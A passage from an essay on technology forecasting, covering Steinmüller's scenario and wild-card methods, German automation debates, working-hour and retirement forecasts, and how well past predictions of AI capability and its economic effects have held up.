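Steinmüller's main way to avoid predicting a single path is to use scenarios. A team usually begins by listing the factors that affect a question, such as energy prices or trade rules, and works out a few possible developments for each. Ten factors with three developments each give 59,049 combinations. The team discards the contradictory ones, chooses a handful that differ in useful ways, and writes each one up. A company can then check whether its plan would work in all of them. *Deutschland neu denken*, a 2018 book that Steinmüller lists among his publications, has eight such scenarios for Germany, ranging from decline in a globalised, digital world to new ways of living and working together.

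A scenario that only varies today's trends will still miss the discoveries that cause the first kind of error. Steinmüller uses wild cards to address this. Planners take a scenario or an existing plan, suppose that an unlikely event has happened, and work out what would follow and which early signs they might notice. His 2004 book on the subject includes a catalogue of 57 wild cards. A catalogue cannot contain a discovery that nobody has imagined, but it can get people used to the thought that their main assumption might fail. The Japanese experts of 1971, for example, could have asked which of their forecasts would still hold if oil became much more expensive, even without foreseeing the oil shock.

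Royal Dutch Shell did something like this. In 1972 planners led by Pierre Wack presented the company's managers with scenarios in which oil-exporting countries forced up the price. According to the planners, Shell reacted faster than its competitors when that happened the next year. This is the most famous success of scenario planning, but much of the evidence for it comes from people who worked on it. Companies whose scenarios missed the important changes have had less reason to write about them.

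Steinmüller has kept to this approach. *Envisioning Uncertain Futures*, a 2019 volume on scenarios in public security, mobility and water use, presents scenarios as a way to analyse, stimulate the imagination and capture wild cards. In 1997 he had found long-range forecasts lacking in imagination, and in 2019 he and Aharon Hauptman published an article subtitled "Imagination as a Dimension of Foresight". His 2025 contribution to the Finnish government's report on the future is titled "Scenarios can be enriched with wild cards".

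Imagination has its own bias, however, because frightening events come to mind easily. *Gefühlte Zukunft* (The Felt Future), a 2022 book on emotions in futures research also on Steinmüller's list, raises the question of where foresight turns into "fearsight". A wild card can be a pleasant surprise, such as a very cheap battery, and a planner who considers only disasters will be unprepared for it.

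Steinmüller's remedy for errors about which technology will win is to study social needs. Researchers start with what people will want to do, then consider several technologies that might allow it. This helps with combinations of technologies and with the uncertain last stage of a product's life. If AT&T had asked about the need to see distant relatives, it would have been right in the long run, since video calls are now ordinary, but still wrong about the device and about when people would pay for it. Text messaging shows the limits of the method, because few customers in 1990 could have told a researcher that they needed it.

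Steinmüller also keeps the Delphi study, but he would use it to structure a debate, with the expected dates as a starting point. If one group of experts answers 2010 and another answers "never", the organisers should ask each group for its reasons. This can help with the bias that funding causes, since other panelists can challenge a researcher who promises early success. It will not help much if everyone on the panel depends on the same ministry. He returned to the method in a 2023 paper on the practical challenges of the "classic" Delphi.

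The Steinmüllers' 2006 book on technologies combines several of these ideas. After an introduction to what they call the art of technology foresight, it covers 16 fields of application, with separate outlooks for 2010, 2020 and 2050. Each field also has a "plus ultra", a section on what else might be possible. The 2010 outlook was only four years ahead, so it dealt mostly with products already in development, which Steinmüller thinks are the most predictable. The "plus ultra" lets them include bolder ideas without giving a date. This is a sensible way to separate forecasts from speculation, but it also means that nobody can count the bolder ideas as misses.

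### How to show that a scenario is wrong

An obvious objection to this approach is that it cannot fail. A forecast that something will happen by 2015 is wrong if it hasn't happened by then. But if a futures researcher describes four possible worlds and adds a list of unlikely events, almost anything that happens will resemble something in the report, so a client has no way to tell good work from bad.

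One reply is that people can judge such work when they receive it. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, argues that statements about the future can be valid only in terms of present knowledge: the evidence behind them, the consistency of their assumptions and the soundness of the reasoning. Steinmüller co-edited a handbook of standards and quality criteria for futures research, published in 2015 and in English in 2022, which is meant to make such judgements less arbitrary. Readers could have checked his own extrapolation in this way in 1997, because twelve doublings multiply a quantity by 4,096, not by a thousand.

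This reply is correct but incomplete, because careful reasoning can still lead to useless scenarios, and events can show that they are useless. A set of scenarios fails if what happens lies outside all of them, for instance if the oil price reaches twice the highest value the authors considered. A narrower range is more likely to fail but gives a client more information. Authors can make the test stricter by naming a few measurable signs for each scenario, with dates and probabilities, and then scoring them as the organisers of forecasting tournaments do.

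Calling an event unlikely is also a forecast. If the 57 wild cards each had a 5 per cent chance of happening within twenty years, about three of them should have happened by 2024. Twenty would mean that the risk estimates were far too low, and none would be mild evidence that they were too high. The catalogue is now old enough to check, though someone would first have to decide what counts as each event, which raises the same problems as in the Japanese surveys.

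## Automation and electronic brains

People have been forecasting the automatic factory and the thinking machine since the 1950s. Some of the predicted dates passed decades ago, and experts are still setting new ones. These forecasts are therefore a good test of Steinmüller's explanations, especially the rule of thumb that short-term forecasts are too optimistic and long-term ones too cautious.

### What both German states expected

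Older machines had replaced muscles, but a worker still had to watch and adjust them. Automation was meant to do this too. In a steel mill, for example, a sensor measures the thickness of the sheet, a controller compares it with the target, and a motor moves the rollers closer together if the sheet is too thick. Then the sensor measures again. Engineers call this loop feedback. Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener presented in a 1948 book, treated feedback as a principle common to machines and animals, and its followers soon applied it to whole societies.

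Schwarz (2015), in *Werkzeuge der Geschichte* (Tools of History), compares the automation debates in the two German states. In the 1950s and 1960s, people in both states expected automation to raise productivity, incomes and consumption, and some enthusiasts in each wanted to steer the economy by feedback. The politics differed, with West Germans arguing over whether they were living through a "second industrial revolution", while East German doctrine was that a "scientific-technical revolution" would overcome capitalism. In 1957 the West German sociologist Helmut Schelsky observed that the old utopias had worn out and that new technical possibilities were taking their place.

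West Germans also worried about being replaced. Hessler (2015), in *Die Ersetzung des Menschen* (The Replacement of Man), shows how the popular name for the computer, "electronic brain", fed this fear. Descartes had compared the human body to a machine but thought the mind set people apart, and the computer seemed to threaten that distinction. Siegfried Balke, the minister for atomic affairs, wrote in 1957 that people's place in the work process was among the hardest questions of automation. At a large trade union conference in 1963, a speaker called on lawyers, doctors, sociologists and everyone else to find a way for people to remain human in an almost perfect technical world. Engineers replied in their association's journal that people would stay in charge. They may have been right, but Hessler notes that they were also defending their own work.

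According to Schwarz's dissertation, *Zauberschlüssel zu einem Zukunftsparadies der Menschheit* (Magic Key to a Future Paradise for Humanity), the East German ruling party's commission on technical progress held that automation caused social harm only under capitalism.

### Forecasting by decree

East Germany had popular books about the future before it had any futures research. Steinmüller recounts in *Futures Studies in the European Ex-socialist Countries* that the party at first rejected cybernetics as "bourgeois", and that Marxism-Leninism seemed to answer every question about the future. In their 1959 book *Unsere Welt von morgen* (Our World of Tomorrow), Karl Böhm and Rolf Dörge described computers, automated factories, nuclear energy and space travel, and repeatedly reminded readers that plenty would come only with socialism. That same year the novelist Stefan Heym, later a dissident,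 repeated the slogan that the future had already begun and could be seen in the Soviet Union.

During the 1960s the philosopher Georg Klaus made cybernetics respectable, and the government, which was reforming its planning system, wanted better information about trends. The party adopted a new discipline, *Prognostik* (prognostics), and declared it "a decisive instrument of scientific leadership". Forecasts were supposed to shape the plan, and experience with the plan to improve the next forecast, in a feedback loop like the one between the controller and the rollers in the steel mill.

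East Germany's planners did not act on the forecasts, so prognostics had no real influence on the plan and could not serve as feedback. Steinmüller describes a widening gap between optimistic long-term visions and the problems of planning the next four years. The field's one dedicated institute, attached to the Council of Ministers, did not last long, and most studies elsewhere were about philosophy and method.

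A more basic reason, according to Steinmüller, is that the party already claimed to know how history would end, which left no room for alternatives. This was the most extreme case of the single-path forecasting he criticizes, because the state enforced the path. The state even chose forecasts by their conclusions. East Germany was usually closed to Western ideas, but it published *Der Wettlauf zum Jahr 2000* (The Race to the Year 2000), by the West German economist Fritz Baade, because Baade predicted that the East would win.

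Steinmüller dates the end of prognostics in East Germany to about 1972. The country lacked the industry to "overtake without catching up", in the slogan of the time. It had to cut investment in advanced technology, and people wanted a higher standard of living. By the time he joined the Academy's cybernetics institute in 1977, the optimism was over. In the 1980s officials classified studies whose results party leaders disliked, such as research on far-right tendencies among young people.

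As late as 1984, the economist Erich Hanke forecast that communism would arrive between 2020 and 2030, when every family earned about 5,000 East German marks a month. That is about 2,560 euros at the one-to-one rate used for wages in the 1990 currency union. The average German household now has more than that after tax, without adjusting for inflation, but communism has not arrived. Steinmüller calls the fall of the Berlin Wall a wild card that very few people foresaw.

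Steinmüller blames the dictatorship only in part. Futures studies also had trouble getting into West German universities, and he thinks the field still struggles for acceptance.

### Factories without workers

The clearest deadline for full automation came from the American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That would have made a factory without workers possible by 1985.

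In 1983 Volkswagen opened Hall 54 in Wolfsburg, where robots took over about a quarter of the final assembly of the new Golf. Although it was one of the most automated car assembly lines in the world, people still did most of the assembly and had to step in when the robots stopped. A robot of that time could fit a part only if it was exactly where the program specified, while a person could cope with a bent clip or a cable hanging in the way.

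Some workerless production did arrive. The Japanese company Fanuc has run plants in which robots work for weeks with no one on the line, building other robots. But this approach suits only a narrow range of standard products. In 2023 German manufacturers had about 429 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, among the highest densities in the world. More than seven million people in Germany still work in manufacturing.

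Machine tools that follow a program came between the hand-operated machine and the factory without workers. In numerical control, a punched tape directs the cutting tool. Later machines had a built-in computer, so operators could change the program on the spot. Schwarz traces how East German toolmakers caught up in numerical control while their West German competitors were still sceptical, and how only the West Germans then managed the move to built-in computers. East Germany's claims about automation might have looked quite reasonable to an observer comparing the two countries around 1970.

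### The four-hour day and retirement at fifty

Forecasters expected automation to give people more free time. In 1967 the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber popularised a Hudson Institute forecast that in about 2000 Americans would work seven hours a day, four days a week, 39 weeks a year. That is 1,092 hours a year, but Americans actually worked about 1,830.

In the introduction to their 2006 book on technologies, *Der Blick ins 21. Jahrhundert*, which is on Z_punkt's website, the Steinmüllers discuss the hope of a "leisure society" with a four-hour day. They conclude that it did not come true and that working hours per head had fallen only somewhat in recent decades. Over a longer period the fall is quite large, from roughly 2,150 hours a year per worker in West Germany in 1960 to about 1,340 in Germany in 2023. A four-hour day on 220 working days would be 880 hours a year,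 so Germany has gone almost two thirds of the way from the 1960 level to a four-hour day.

But this average makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. About four in ten German employees now work part time, and very few did in 1960. Many of them are women who would not have had a paid job then, so the average is shorter partly because more people have jobs. A full-time employee still works close to eight hours a day.

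In the 1972 television film, Mr B. could retire at fifty in the year 2000, a forecast that was further from the truth. The average age at which Germans began drawing an old-age pension was about 62 in 2000 and is now nearly 65. Germans do spend much longer in retirement than their grandparents did, drawing a pension for about twenty years compared with ten in 1960. This is mostly because people live longer, and automation had little to do with it.

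To explain why the predicted leisure did not arrive, the Steinmüllers cite the Social Democrat Eduard Bernstein, who wrote in 1909 that each product took less labour than before but people now wanted vastly more products. They use the same reasoning against the "myth" that technology destroys jobs. They estimate that Germany has probably lost at least 100 million jobs since about 1800, in farming, textiles, mining and elsewhere, and gained about as many. In 2006, when more than one in ten people in the German labour force were out of work, they blamed outdated ways of organising work. Unemployment then halved by 2019 while factories kept installing robots, which supports their argument. But the fact that job gains have roughly matched losses for two centuries doesn't prove that new jobs will always appear, or that the people who lose old jobs will get the new ones.

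### Machines that reason

In a 1957 lecture, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, if the rules allowed it to compete, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. It is harder to say when their prediction about a theorem came true. In 1976 a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, but two mathematicians had designed the argument. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s, without human guidance. By 2026 AI systems were proving famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That prediction was therefore between nine and almost sixty years late, depending on how important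 the theorem has to be and how much of the work the machine has to do.

People stop counting an ability as intelligence as soon as a machine has it, which also makes such forecasts hard to score. The philosopher Vincent Müller calls this the curse of artificial intelligence in *In 30 Schritten zum Mond* (To the Moon in 30 Steps, 2018). People used to regard chess as a mark of a clever person, but decided it was nothing special after computers mastered it. An assessor who waits for general agreement that machines reason may therefore never get it. Simon and Newell mostly avoided this problem by naming specific tasks.

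The popular image of the electronic brain was also wrong about where the machine would be. Rothenhäusler and Dobroć point out in *Vergangenen und gegenwärtigen Zukünften auf der Spur*, the introduction to *2000 Revisited*, that Mr B. has no home computer or email and gets his newspaper by fax. The Steinmüllers describe the personal computer as more or less a typewriter plus a television, two things most homes already had. It is one of the combinations of known technologies that Steinmüller lists among the sources of error.

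### Steinmüller on robots and the electronic oracle

Steinmüller and Steinmüller titled the AI chapter of their 2006 book "The Long March of Robots", which suggests that they expected slow progress. But they did expect progress, as they placed AI among the fields of application and kept a separate chapter for technologies that would remain utopian.

Steinmüller (2022) later considered what AI could do for his own profession in *Kann Künstliche Intelligenz Zukunftsforschung?* (Can Artificial Intelligence Do Futures Research?), a "speculative" essay based on a talk he gave in March 2021. The journal printed it with replies from other researchers. A summary on his website, *The Electronic Pythia*, is named after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi and describes reliable predictions from a supercomputer as an old vision that AI has revived. He wrote that AI in foresight was so far limited to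 some data analysis and to horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. His longer-term scenarios included gradual progress with AI for specific tasks, and teams that combine researchers and AI systems.

His description of the present went out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, scores AI systems' forecasts of future events with the Brier score, on which lower is better. In October 2025 it reported scores of 0.101 for the best system and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. It estimated that AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026. But the questions are mostly short-range and have clear answers, so a good score is little evidence that a machine can write a useful scenario for 2050.

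### Do near AI dates still come too early?

Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts fit the rule of thumb well, since they covered a short period and were far too optimistic. Later forecasts of human-level AI look more like those of nuclear fusion. Around 2013 Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed experts about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do more or less every human job. They asked when the chance of one existing would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the median answer for 50 per cent was about 2040. Simon had expected much the same thing by 1985, so the forecast date had slipped by about 55 years in less than 50 years. Müller warned against trusting such answers too much. He noted that they usually fall 25 to 30 years ahead, far enough for people to assume that someone will have solved the remaining problems.

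Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2022 and again in 2023, and the year by which respondents saw an even chance moved closer, from 2060 to 2047. Forecasts from science fiction publishing were not obviously bolder. In *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024*, a yearbook to which Steinmüller contributed an essay on his experiences with AI, Wylutzki and Kettlitz (2024) guessed that developing a robot child like the one in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* would take at least as long as making the film had. Stanley Kubrick began developing the film around 1980 and it came out in 2001. A similar 21 years would put the robot child in the mid-2040s at the earliest.

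Nobody can score these forecasts yet. Even if such a machine arrived in 2030, a forecast of a 50 per cent chance by 2040 would not have been wrong, because it allows for a fair chance of an earlier date.

Narrower forecasts have come due. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who gave probabilities, discussed them in teams and could revise them. In 2025 it checked the short-range answers. Four questions asked how well AI would do on tests of reasoning and knowledge. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to results as good as the actual ones:

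| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY: questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the experts' 8.6 per cent gets 0.84. These forecasts were only about three years ahead and were much too cautious, so the claim that short-range forecasts are too optimistic is wrong for AI test results.

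The failures on the four questions are not independent, because they share a cause in the rapid progress of language models, much as many of the Japanese misses shared a cause in the oil shock. But other forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier. In August 2021 a group commissioned by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH to be about 13 per cent by June 2022, when it was actually 50 per cent.

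The rule did hold on other questions in the 2022 tournament. Participants expected the price of green hydrogen to fall faster than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to spread faster than they did. Coates and Linstone's explanation, that experts underestimate the work of making a reliable product, can account for both results. A hydrogen plant needs land, permits, electricity and buyers, whereas an AI system can get a top score on a mathematics test as soon as its developers have trained it.

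### From test scores to finished work

If that explanation is right, forecasts about the use of AI should still be too optimistic in the short term. In 2016, for example, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become good at recognising many conditions, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses.

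This agrees with Wise's finding that predictions of a technology's effects are less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. The sociologists Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski draw a similar lesson from the history of AI promises. They think some of the promises and some of the fears will not come true, but they do not expect another "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse.

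Software is a harder test for this view, because programmers took up AI early and can distribute a finished program almost for free. A 2026 study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which MIT Sloan described that September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and fit it into a working product, and faster coding does not speed up those steps by the same amount.

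Downloads did not keep up with the extra software either. Bernstein thought machines had not reduced work because people wanted ever more of what the machines made, but so far there is little sign of such demand for the additional software.
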